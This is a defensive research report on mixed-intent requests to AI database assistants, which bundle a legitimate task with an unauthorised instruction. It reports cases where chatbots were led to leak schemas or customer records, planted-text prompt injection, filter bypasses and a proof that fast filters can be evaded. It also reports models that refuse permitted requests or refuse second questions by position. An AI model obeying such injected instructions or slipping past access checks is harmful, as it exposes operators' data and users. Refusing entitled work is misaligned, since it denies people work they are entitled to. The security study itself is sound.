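# Mixed-intent requests: malicious instructions bundled with legitimate tasks, and why input screening misses them

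## What is a mixed-intent request, and what kind of application receives it?

A mixed-intent request is one message to an AI application that combines a legitimate task with an instruction the user has no right to give. For example, an employee might ask a company's data assistant for last month's sales in the northern region and, in the same message, for the salaries of three colleagues. Asking for the sales figures is part of the employee's job, but the company doesn't allow this employee to see the salary records.

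Operators can put an input screen in front of such an application to filter each message before the main model acts on it. Some screens look for wording known from earlier attacks. Others, called intent filters, estimate whether the message seems malicious. An unauthorised instruction can pass an intent filter inside a message that reads like ordinary work, as a security tester reported in Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack*.

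The problem arises mainly in database assistants, applications in which a language model turns a plain-language question into a database query and the surrounding software runs the query and reports the result. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, uses two questions to show how this differs from searching documents. To explain a company's return policy, an assistant can find the right document and summarise it. No document contains the number of open orders for a particular customer, so the assistant has to write a query, run it and put the result into words. The model's output is therefore code that acts on live data.

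Companies now sell such assistants widely. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (September 2026) introduced a Data agent for ChatGPT Work that connects to Amazon Redshift, Google BigQuery, Snowflake and other company databases. The data company Databricks offers a similar product called Genie.

### One question, step by step

*Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) explains the process with the example of a shop manager who asks for today's sales numbers. The basic pipeline it describes has no input screen. If the operator has added one, the screen checks the manager's request first and lets it through.

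The application then builds a prompt from a template containing the operator's instructions, which tell the model to act as a database expert and reply in a fixed format. The software adds the schema (a description of the database's tables and columns, not the records in them) and the manager's question. The model receives all of this as one continuous text. Commercial products add more material. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, Genie also draws on example queries, earlier turns of the chat and sample values from selected columns, so the prompt can contain a little real data before any query has run.

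The model uses the prompt to write a query in SQL, the standard database language. For the manager's question, the query would add up the amounts of all sales dated today. The software extracts the query from the model's reply and sends it to the database.

The database applies the permissions of whichever login submits the query, which may not be the manager's. An application can use a single login, the application account, for all its users, and Pedro and colleagues observe that assistants often have broad credentials. Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces*, which documents one integration of Genie, describes two arrangements. In the first, each query runs with the user's own credentials. In the second, every query runs as the person who built the assistant, and Microsoft warns that users may then see data they lack individual permission to see. The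 second arrangement can make the assistant a confused deputy, a privileged program that uses its privileges for someone who lacks them.

Finally, the software adds the query's result to the prompt and calls the model a second time. The model writes the answer as a sentence, which gives a total of $42,315 in the example from Pedro and colleagues. To the manager, the assistant seems to have just looked up the figure.

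Newer assistants repeat the middle steps many times. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that checks its own intermediate results. If a query returns no rows because of a faulty filter, the agent investigates, changes its approach and tries again. One message can set off a series of queries, and the input screen finishes checking that message before the agent writes the first query.

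### Where a control can sit

A control can go at any of four points in this sequence, and different information is available at each. An input screen runs before the model, when it has the user's words and perhaps the user's identity, but no query. It therefore has to predict from the wording what the model will do.

Once the model has written a query, software can inspect the code. Pedro and colleagues recommend a filter that allows only certain kinds of statement, such as those that read data, and a rewriting step that limits a query to the current user's own records. Databricks likewise restricts the queries Genie generates to reading data. A read-only rule protects against queries deleting or changing data, but it doesn't block the salary question above, which only reads data.

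Database permissions can limit which tables, rows and columns a login may access. How useful they are for a database assistant depends on which login it uses. Genie checks data access under the end user's identity and returns an empty response when the user asks about data they may not access. OpenAI's Data agent enforces the restrictions of the connected account, and Xu and colleagues' in-house agent applies each employee's existing table permissions.

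The last place for a check is after the results come back and before the model turns them into an answer. The software can mask sensitive fields, or a second model can inspect the data for suspicious content.

Ahmed argues that checks on authority belong outside the language model and before execution, so that nothing the model writes can expand the data a user may see. The system must work out which customer or business area a question concerns before it can run some of these checks. Ahmed tested the design on 21 questions over synthetic data, with four user roles and two data sources. An assistant that translated each question and ran it directly committed seven authorisation violations. One with added policy and validation stages committed none, and the two were equally accurate on the questions they answered. The test is small, and it doesn't cover finding a second instruction in a message,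 the step that matters most for mixed-intent requests, because both assistants received the meaning of each question already worked out.

### Bundled, split and indirect instructions

Whether a request is mixed-intent depends on what data the user is allowed to have, regardless of motive. Ahmed discusses questions that span several data sources, only some of which the user may open. An employee can ask such a question in good faith, without knowing which sources are off limits. The system must then refuse the whole request, answer the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the employee to narrow the question. An attacker can send a message of exactly the same form. An intent filter checks only whether a message seems malicious, which is a separate question from whether its sender is allowed to have the data.

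A split request spreads a malicious aim over several messages or sessions, each of which looks harmless alone. A mixed-intent request contains the full unauthorised instruction in one message, so a reader who examined every clause could find it. To catch a split request, a detector has to consider the user's accumulated requests. The two can occur together, since one step of a split request may be bundled with a legitimate task.

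Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its operator's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. A mixed-intent request is a direct injection if its second instruction overrides the operator's instructions, but it doesn't have to override them. For example, if the operator's instructions don't mention salaries and the application account can read salary data, the model may produce the figures without violating any of its instructions.

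In indirect prompt injection, the malicious text sits in data that the model later processes, and the user may be innocent. Pedro and colleagues give the example of an online job board. An attacker posts a job description containing an instruction to report that there are no vacancies. When another user asks for recent openings, the assistant retrieves the posting and the model follows the planted instruction. Screening the user's message would not catch this attack, because the message is harmless and the instruction enters with the query results. Pedro and colleagues use "prompt-to-SQL injection" for both direct and indirect attacks on database assistants that result in a harmful query.

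Classical SQL injection is older and works differently. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a user's entry, such as a name from a web form, into a line of SQL. An attacker enters a fragment of code instead of a name, and the database executes it as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the fixed command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database treats the entry as a value whatever it contains.

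That remedy does not carry over to language models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a language model has no comparable division between instructions and data, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. A database assistant adds a further difficulty, because the user sends plain language with no code in it and the model writes the SQL itself. That SQL can be well formed and still fetch something the user should not get.

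### Why people put several tasks in one message

Bundling appears to be common in ordinary use, so an operator can't simply treat it as a warning sign. The best-known figure comes from *Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Labeling for Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2019), which reports that about 52% of the examples in an internal Amazon dataset expressed more than one intent, with an average of 1.6 per message. "Intent" in this literature means a task the user wants done and implies neither good nor bad faith. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) uses the word in the same way when it describes a company chatbot that classifies a user's intent as query writing, data finding or query fixing to route the question to the right component.

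Examples show why people put several requests in one message. One user asks for a cab from the airport in Seattle and a hotel to stay in, naming the city once for both bookings. Another asks for a list of flights and their cost, where the second question makes little sense without the first. Some pairs are unrelated and simply occurred to the user at the same moment. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (Wu, Fang et al., 2025) cites a traveller who asks what type of aircraft an airline uses and what time zone Denver is in. A test question in *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) combines one day's exercise sessions with the previous day's sleep score. Designers of workplace systems also plan for such messages. *Planning Agents on an Ego-Trip* (2025) lists several independent requests in one message as one of the standard classes of enterprise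 query.

Bundling is much more common in some applications than in others. In ATIS, a public collection of airline enquiries, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found several intents in only about 2% of test examples. The 52% figure comes from one company's unpublished data, and Wu and colleagues repeat it without adding a second measurement. Researchers built the test sets now in common use by joining single questions with "and", in proportions they chose, so those sets can't show how common bundling is. None of these figures comes from a database assistant. Still, in some services about half of all traffic is bundled for ordinary reasons, so bundling is useless there as a sign of malice.

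### Three measures of a detector

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. If harmless messages resembled the Amazon data, a crude rule that flags every message containing more than one task would have a false positive rate of 52%.

The false negative rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector misses. If testers send 50 malicious messages and the detector misses 10, the rate is 20%.

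Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious input above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two malicious messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one malicious and one harmless message, the malicious message scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one of the two malicious messages and flags one of the three harmless ones.

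When attacks are rare, even a screen with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Among 10,000 messages of which 10 are malicious, a screen with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 20% catches 8 attacks and raises about 200 false alarms, so only one alarm in 26 is real. All three measures also depend on which malicious messages the testers include. If the test includes only malicious messages that are malicious from start to finish, a screen can have a low false negative rate and still let most mixed-intent requests through.

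## Has this been seen in deployed applications?

In at least one published case, a mixed-intent request worked against a company's chatbot. An authorized security tester sent the request, which returned a schema, not customer records. The other evidence comes from tests of open-source assistants, reported flaws in the software libraries behind such assistants, and field tests that used other methods. Reports from 2026 also show people using prompt injection for their own ends, but they placed text where AI agents would read it instead of sending bundled requests to a database assistant.

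### The Synack case

A tester for Synack, a security company whose testers attack its clients' systems, was given an AI chatbot as a target. The tester's account does not include the client's name or a date.

The chatbot presented itself as a front end to several "expert agents", each responsible for a different kind of question. The tester spent hours trying standard prompt injection techniques and older attacks on web applications, but always got the same stock reply, an offer to pass the request to one of the agents. The tester concluded that a screen was rejecting the messages.

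The server was returning the whole history of attempts with each reply, and the tester saw there that a few earlier prompts had worked, although the same prompts failed when sent again. Another researcher then suggested in a post that the screen might be an intent filter. These two discoveries led the tester to stop trying to make hostile messages look harmless and to begin with the kind of request the chatbot normally handled.

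The successful message combined a routine question about how many projects of a certain type an organisation had with an instruction to describe a database table. The immediate reply contained the table's structure and column information, labelled as the result of an SQL query.

This showed that an untrusted user could make the chatbot run a database operation outside its normal service, and that the chatbot had more database access than the user should have had. A schema shows an attacker what data the database holds. Testers at the internet infrastructure company Akamai found a similar weakness in other assistants, which often protected sensitive information but gave out the background an attacker would need much more readily.

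The tester doesn't report obtaining any records. An attempt to run system commands also failed because the chatbot began to time out. The tester suspected a command filter or an isolated environment but couldn't tell which.

The account is Synack's own, and outsiders can't check it without knowing the client. The tester also saw the system only from outside, so the stock reply could have come from a routing component that failed to match a message to an agent, rather than from an intent filter. According to Synack's summary, the filter rejected every direct attempt, but the tester mentions earlier prompts that had worked and doesn't say how often the successful message worked when repeated. An intent filter is a plausible explanation, but the account doesn't prove there was one.

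The tester classifies the finding as prompt injection and excessive agency, not SQL injection. Excessive agency means an AI system has more access or freedom to act than its task requires. Unlike an attacker in classical SQL injection, the tester wrote to a language model, and the AI agent carried out the database operation. The added instruction contained a short database command, but the command could reach the database only through the agent.

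How the flaw is classified affects how to fix it. Parameterised queries would not help, because this chatbot had no fixed command to protect. The tester blames insufficient limits on what a user could make the agent do.

### A chatbot that handed over records

A second field test obtained real customer data without bundling malicious instructions with a legitimate task. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a chatbot that the firm found during a routine scan of a client's internet-facing systems. The chatbot was a development version that should not have been public, and it logged every visitor in as an administrator.

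The tester spent an hour trying prompt injection without success. But the chatbot explained that it turned users' requests into SQL queries and passed them to other agents to run, and it listed the tables those agents could reach. When the tester asked for the full contents of a customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was too large and offered the first 100 rows instead. The tester accepted and received sensitive customer data. The client took the site down the same day.

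The tester asked openly for the data and attached no legitimate task, so this was not a mixed-intent request. As in the Synack case, though, the chatbot resisted hostile messages and then complied with a request that resembled its normal work. Black Lantern Security also classified the cause as excessive agency. The site was an unfinished product with no working login, so the case is weak evidence about assistants that a company has prepared for release.

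*Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* describes an earlier Synack case in which a tester got past a weak login page, found a chatbot behind it and gained full access to the database and the server's files.

### Tests of five open-source assistants

Pedro and colleagues tested this more systematically. They searched for public applications built on widely used frameworks for connecting language models to other software, and favoured those with signs of real use. They ran five of these applications, which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in isolated environments, where two analysts attacked them by hand.

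The analysts tried three kinds of attack. In the first, the user typed an instruction to change the database despite a rule against doing so. The other two relied on text an attacker had already planted in the database. One made the assistant give a false answer, as in the job board example, and the other made it run another query that changed data.

| Application | Direct change to data | False answer from planted text | Change to data from planted text |
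|---|---|---|---|
| Dataherald (GPT-4 only) | Not applicable | Worked | Not applicable |
| streamlit-agent-sql | Worked | Worked | Worked with GPT-4, failed with GPT-3.5 |
| streamlit-agent-mrkl | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| qabot | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Na2SQL | Worked | Worked | Not applicable |

Twenty-two of the 23 applicable attacks succeeded, counting each application-model pair separately. The one failure involved GPT-3.5, the weaker model.

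Design limits ruled out the remaining combinations. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, so planted text that arrives with the results can't trigger a second query. At least one application's own code blocked all queries that change data, which prevented both kinds of unauthorised change. Neither limit prevented false answers, which need only one query that reads data. Limits on prompt length made some attacks harder, but Pedro and colleagues don't regard them as full protection.

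The team also trained a small language model on 361 malicious prompts from the manual tests and used it to generate new attacks on the same five applications. These attacks reproduced almost half of the original successes. GPT-4 was harder to manipulate than GPT-3.5, both for the small model and for the human testers, who had to word their prompts more carefully. Pedro and colleagues advise developers not to rely on that difference, because it didn't stop a determined attacker.

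These results show that the assistants had few effective controls after the model wrote its query. They are weaker evidence about mixed-intent requests, because the direct attack tried to override the operator's instructions and didn't hide behind a legitimate task, and the article doesn't describe an input screen in any of the five applications. All three attacks either changed data or falsified an answer, so none tested whether a user could read someone else's records. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the success rates may not hold for assistants built on current models.

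### Reported flaws in software libraries

Pedro and colleagues also cite three entries from the public catalogue of software flaws, where each flaw has a CVE number. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes these entries, usually with a severity score out of 10. An entry records that a flaw exists, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm.

The article's first number, CVE-2024-36189, appears to be a misprint. *CVE-2024-36189* (2024) concerns Adobe Experience Manager, a product for managing websites, and is unrelated to language models. The article probably meant NVD's *CVE-2023-36189*, which differs by one digit and describes a flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models. An attacker could obtain sensitive information through the component that connects a model to an SQL database. The flaw affects versions before 0.0.247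 and has a score of 7.5, which counts as high. An October 2024 assessment in OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) lists its exploitation as "none".

The second entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-8309*, also concerns LangChain and describes "SQL injection through prompt injection". The affected component queries graph databases, which store items and the links between them. An attacker could read, change or delete data, including that of other customers of the same service.

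Assessors disagree about how serious this flaw is. The US standards agency NIST scored it 9.8, or critical, while the bug-reporting platform huntr.dev gave it 4.9, or medium. In its *CVE-2024-8309*, the software company Red Hat also scored it 4.9 and rated its impact as low. Red Hat points out that LangChain had already told developers in its documentation to restrict the component's access, and that an attacker needs an application that exposes the component to user input. The severity therefore depends heavily on how each developer sets up the database connection. A public chatbot that gives the component a powerful login, for example, would be open to serious harm. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) lists exploitation as a proof of concept, meaning that someone has demonstrated that the attack works.

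The third entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-67509*, describes a failure of the kind of query filter discussed earlier. Neuron, a framework for building AI agents in PHP, included a database tool that was supposed only to read data. The tool checked the first word of each query and looked for other words on a forbidden list. The list omitted commands that write files, so an attacker who could influence the query might have been able to place files on the database server. The attack would work only if the database login had permission to write files and the server allowed them in a useful location. Neuron's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.8.12.

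A companion entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-67510*, covers Neuron's database-writing tool, which ran any SQL it received. This matched the tool's name and purpose, but the entry describes it as a high-risk capability once prompt injection can influence what the tool runs.

Many developers use the same libraries, so one flaw can appear in many applications. Pedro and colleagues call the entries "incidents", but none describes a victim or a request that got past an input screen because it was bundled with a legitimate task.

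### Demonstrations and real misuse in 2026

Most of the AI security failures described here that were disclosed in 2026 were demonstrations by researchers. *How a Single Prompt Bypassed Amazon Bedrock's Content Moderation* (gfuzzer, 2026) describes one, a Synack engagement in which a single prompt got past both Amazon's content moderation and a separate filter for suspicious patterns. The tester then copied data from connected cloud storage. As in the database problem, the screens failed and the system behind them had access to the data.

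*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports another test, in which a company's support assistant refused every direct question about itself but exposed its internal state when the requested output format changed. The exposed data included retrieved documents and the output of its safety classifier. The first leak came after 130 refusals.

Customer-service chatbots that can act for a company have had similar problems. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards from companies for reporting such flaws. In one demonstration, a chatbot could email a copy of the conversation, and De Ceukelaire used this feature to make it send a phishing message from the company's own address. The chatbot was a confused deputy, and the misused privilege was email rather than database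 access. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

Prompt injection has also been reported outside research. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for the same type of attack.

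Alibaba Cloud has also used the technique. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company had been prompting AI agents to share local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said in December that it would stop.

These cases show that people now use prompt injection to get money or information. But all of them used indirect injection, and none targeted a database assistant. None of the accounts above describes an attacker who used a mixed-intent request to steal or damage a company's records.

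Pedro and colleagues note that public reports of customer databases being deleted through prompt-to-SQL injection are still rare. They suggest this is because companies disclose few such events and database assistants are still fairly new. A company would probably notice a deletion, but data theft through a read query is harder to spot because the database may log the query as ordinary traffic from the application account. The small number of public reports is therefore weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

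## Why does a filter that judges the whole message miss the second instruction?

Hostile messages failed against the Synack chatbot, but a message that began with routine work got through. An intent filter can miss such a message for three reasons. First, a single verdict on the whole message can hide one bad part. Second, developers often train filters on attacks with conspicuous wording, which a mixed-intent request doesn't need. Third, the text may not show whether the sender is allowed to have the data, because that can depend on who the sender is. Better design and training can help with the first two problems, but they can't supply permissions that are missing from the text.

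### One verdict for several tasks

Many input screens are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a classifier of the same name that labels a piece of text either benign or malicious. It has no label for a message that is partly acceptable.

Suppose a screen scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious) and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. An employee asks for last month's sales and three colleagues' salaries in one message. Scored separately, the sales question might get 0.02 and the salary question 0.90, so the screen would block the salary question. If the screen instead gave the whole message the average of those two scores, the message would get 0.46 and both questions would pass.

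A neural network classifier processes all the words together and produces one score, which may be higher or lower than the average of the scores the message's parts would get separately. A single alarming phrase can push a long message over the threshold, while a mildly worded malicious request may barely change the score.

The evidence that surrounding text weakens detection is indirect. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents for prompt injection, reports that existing detectors become much less effective as the text gets longer. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) found that small open models, over repeated attempts, complied with more harmful requests when those requests came with harmless tasks, but it tested the models' own refusals rather than separate filters.

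### The price of judging each part

One remedy is to split the message into tasks, score each one, and block the message if any score reaches the threshold. In the invented example, the filter would then block the message because the salary question scores 0.90.

Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each one. However, this splits the text by length rather than by task. Since 512 tokens is nearly 400 English words, a typical mixed-intent request fits into one segment and still gets a single label.

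Splitting a message by task also gives the screen more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags a harmless part with probability *p*, and its errors on different parts are independent. The probability that it flags at least one of *n* harmless parts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, it would wrongly flag about 5.9% of harmless six-part messages (1 − 0.99⁶). To keep that rate at 1%, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.17%.

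The errors may not be independent, because the parts of a message share a writer and often a subject. If the screen's errors always coincided, the rate for the message would stay at 1%. The rate can't exceed 6%, no matter how the errors are related.

Checking each part separately adds few false alarms when messages are short. With 1.6 tasks per message, the average in the Amazon dataset described earlier, a 1% false alarm rate per part would produce about 160 false alarms in 10,000 harmless messages. If every message had six parts, there would be about 585. Even small increases can matter, though. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that detectors need an extremely low false positive rate to be useful, and that many existing ones don't achieve it.

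A part of a message may also not make sense alone, like the earlier question about the cost of a list of flights. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) address a related problem in material that an AI agent retrieves, such as web pages and emails. They argue that whether a sentence is malicious depends on the user's question and the surrounding text, and that most earlier detectors ignored both.

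The detector judges one sentence at a time but takes the context into account. It converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then does the same for the user's question and the document together, with and without the sentence. The difference between the versions with and without the sentence indicates how much it changes the overall meaning. A classifier uses this difference and the sentence's own numbers to decide whether to delete the sentence before the agent reads the document.

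Liu and colleagues also trained the detector on reworded attacks. Increasing the share of these attacks in the training data made the agent more secure but often less useful. The balance differed between areas of application, so no single share suits every product.

This method is harder to apply to mixed-intent requests. When an agent reads a web page, the user's question is a trusted standard for judging the page, so an instruction unrelated to the question is suspicious. In a mixed-intent request, the user wrote both parts, so neither is a trusted standard for judging the other. Two unrelated tasks in one message may also be ordinary, as in the traveller's question about aircraft and time zones.

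### Training on conspicuous attacks

A screen that examined every part could still miss the salary question if its developers had trained it to recognise something else. Meta's *PromptGuard 2* describes a screen trained to recognise patterns and phrases common in jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, which documents the larger of the screen's two versions, limits the malicious label to text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text would cause harm.

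A polite request for three salaries doesn't try to override anything, so "benign" is the correct label under Meta's definition. The screen is the wrong tool for protecting salary data.

Meta narrowed the definition after finding that an additional label in the first version of Prompt Guard, for text that might lead a model to follow unintended instructions, was too broad to be useful. In Meta's own test, the new version detected 97.5% of English-language jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the old one. That test covered attacks the screen is meant to catch, so it doesn't show how the screen would handle an unauthorised request in ordinary language.

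Narrow training data can limit a screen even when its developer wants it to detect malicious intent in general. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that the training data for defences consists mostly of explicit attacks, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. Training adjusts a classifier to predict the labels in its data, so if certain words predict those labels better than the writer's intent does, the classifier can perform well by relying on the words.

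Li and colleagues tested five screens on two sets of harmless prompts, about 4,000 ordinary ones and 113 containing words that often appear in attacks. They then removed those words from the 113 prompts and tested the screens again. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each screen flagged.

| Screen | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-like words | Same prompts without those words |
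|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because they involve the same prompts. Removing the words cut ProtectAI's false alarm rate by 30 percentage points. Lakera Guard's rate fell by only 11 points, so something else about the 113 prompts must explain most of the gap between its rates on those and on ordinary prompts. Deepset flagged most harmless prompts with or without the words, so its rate hardly changed.

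These figures measure false alarms, not missed attacks, but they show that wording can change a screen's verdict when the intent stays the same. A harmful request without the familiar words may therefore pass. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that model-based filters stopped most conspicuous attacks but passed many that read as ordinary questions. It did not establish that the ordinary wording was the cause. *PromptSleuth* (2025), which proposes a detector based on the tasks in a prompt, also concludes that defences relying on surface patterns either block too much or miss attacks.

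A task's position in the prompt can also make a model more likely to refuse it. Li and colleagues found this in language models given extra training to resist prompt injection, not in separate screens. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into each prompt. On one set of questions, a Llama 3 model without the extra training refused 4% of the second questions. After training with a method called StruQ, it refused 90% of the second questions but only 6% of the first. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data in which attacks tend to appear late in the text.

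Such a model might well refuse the salary question if it came second. But it would also refuse many employees who asked two ordinary questions, and the order of the questions has nothing to do with whether the user is allowed to have the answers.

### Permission depends on who is asking

A request for a database's schema is routine for an administrator and improper for a stranger, even if both type the same words. Similarly, a payroll manager may need the three salaries that the employee in the earlier example isn't allowed to see.

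*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) gives an example with no obviously sensitive wording. A sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The question sounds routine, but to answer it, the database assistant has to combine the sales table with an employee table. The company doesn't let sales analysts see which department each employee belongs to. The same question would be fine from someone with access to both tables.

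Fei and colleagues express the rule mathematically. Each permission specifies a table, a column and an operation, such as reading. The assistant should answer only if the role's set of permissions includes every permission that a correct query for the question requires.

An input screen that receives only the message has neither set. The role's permissions are in the company's access policy. The permissions the query requires depend on the schema, since the analyst's question doesn't mention the employee table. Fei and colleagues built their test by combining 3,160 existing questions with invented job roles, which produced 21,502 cases in which the right decision depends on the role as well as the question.

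Xiao (2026) proves in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* that a filter can't overcome this lack of information. Suppose a filter receives the same text in two situations, and the user has permission in only one of them. A filter that always gives the same answer to the same text must be wrong in one situation. Choosing the answer at random doesn't improve average accuracy. If the filter allows the text with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* when the user has permission and 1 − *p* when the user doesn't, so its average accuracy over the two situations is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ for every *p*.

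Xiao illustrated this with 64 pairs of requests to summarise contact details. The two requests in each pair had identical text, but a separate policy allowed one and forbade the other. A rule based on the text alone was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a rule that used the policy was right in all 128. Xiao designed the pairs to produce this result, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

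A screen's accuracy may look much better in real use, because most people who ask a particular question may be entitled to the answer. If 95 of every 100 people who ask for a schema are administrators, a screen that allows every such request is right 95% of the time, even though it lets through all five people who shouldn't have the schema.

### What happens when the permissions are supplied

Xiao's proof applies only if the filter lacks the information that determines permission, and developers can supply that information. In one test from *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), for example, a model receives the schema, the question, the user's identity and the access policy, and must either write the query or deny access.

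*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails (software that reviews an AI agent's actions) follow this kind of evidence. It placed each of 40 operations, such as payments and software deployments, in four contexts. The user had valid permission in two and lacked it in the other two. Because each operation was the same in all four contexts, a guardrail couldn't succeed by treating all payments as suspicious.

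One of the guardrails, Qwen3Guard, classifies content by a fixed list of harmful categories. It allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. An unauthorised payment isn't harmful content in the way instructions for a weapon are, so a content filter is unlikely to stop it. Two other reviewers, which applied an authorisation policy to the evidence, judged all 160 cases correctly.

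But supplying the evidence didn't guarantee good decisions. Another model with the same policy and evidence allowed 58 forbidden operations. GPT-OSS Safeguard, one of the two reviewers with a perfect score, wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests in a separate test based on published access policies.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten language models acting as agents. It used 135 pairs of situations in which the agent received the same request but should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other. A model passed a pair only if it acted correctly both times. Without information about permissions, the models passed 5.8% of pairs. Since the input was identical in both situations, those passes came from random variation.

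The pass rate rose to 49% when Siu and colleagues added each session's permissions and labels showing who had written each document. The models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but still failed to complete about 37% of authorised ones. In some of these failures, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, such as data from the human resources department, even though the user had permission to use it. *SudoBench* tests the models that act on requests, not input screens, but it shows that a model can be given the relevant permissions and still respond to how a request looks.

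### Intent and entitlement

Whether a user is entitled to data is a separate question from whether they mean harm. An employee may ask in good faith for data they aren't allowed to have, and a perfect intent filter would pass the request. A perfect permission check would pass a request from a payroll clerk who plans to sell the salary file, because the clerk is allowed to read it. An operator who wants to stop both requests needs to check both intent and entitlement.

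The two also call for different kinds of evidence. A company can record permissions, and software can look them up. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that there is no comparable record of intent to check a decision against. Users can give feedback afterwards, but the outcome influences what they report. The paper therefore recommends that systems report compliance with rules as a plain pass or fail, and give a separate estimate of intent, clearly labelled as uncertain.

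The paper mainly addresses whether an action matches what the user wanted. The same reasoning applies to whether a user means harm, which is harder to judge because a malicious user has a reason to hide their intent. An intent filter's score is therefore always an estimate, and a low score doesn't show that the user is entitled to anything.

### Could a better filter settle it?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself.

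Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a second source of prompts that can make that model produce harmful output. The second source takes about as much computing power to run as the first, but no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle encrypts a message so that creating the puzzle takes little computation but solving it takes a large, predictable amount. In the original design, the solver must square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip these steps, or split them among several computers, without knowing the large number's secret factors. The puzzle's creator knows these factors and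 can use them as a shortcut.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in innocent-looking text. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and recover the instruction, but the filter doesn't, and without solving the puzzle it can't detect that the text contains a puzzle.

The theorem therefore requires the filter to have less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and the operator would then need to make the filter safe. The main theorem does not cover an operator who uses a second copy of the main model as a filter. Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, but in one the model shares a secret key with the attacker, and in the other the attacker relies on the model's public key.

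The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters must fail for the models companies use today. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that seem artificial in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models behave like the one in the proof.

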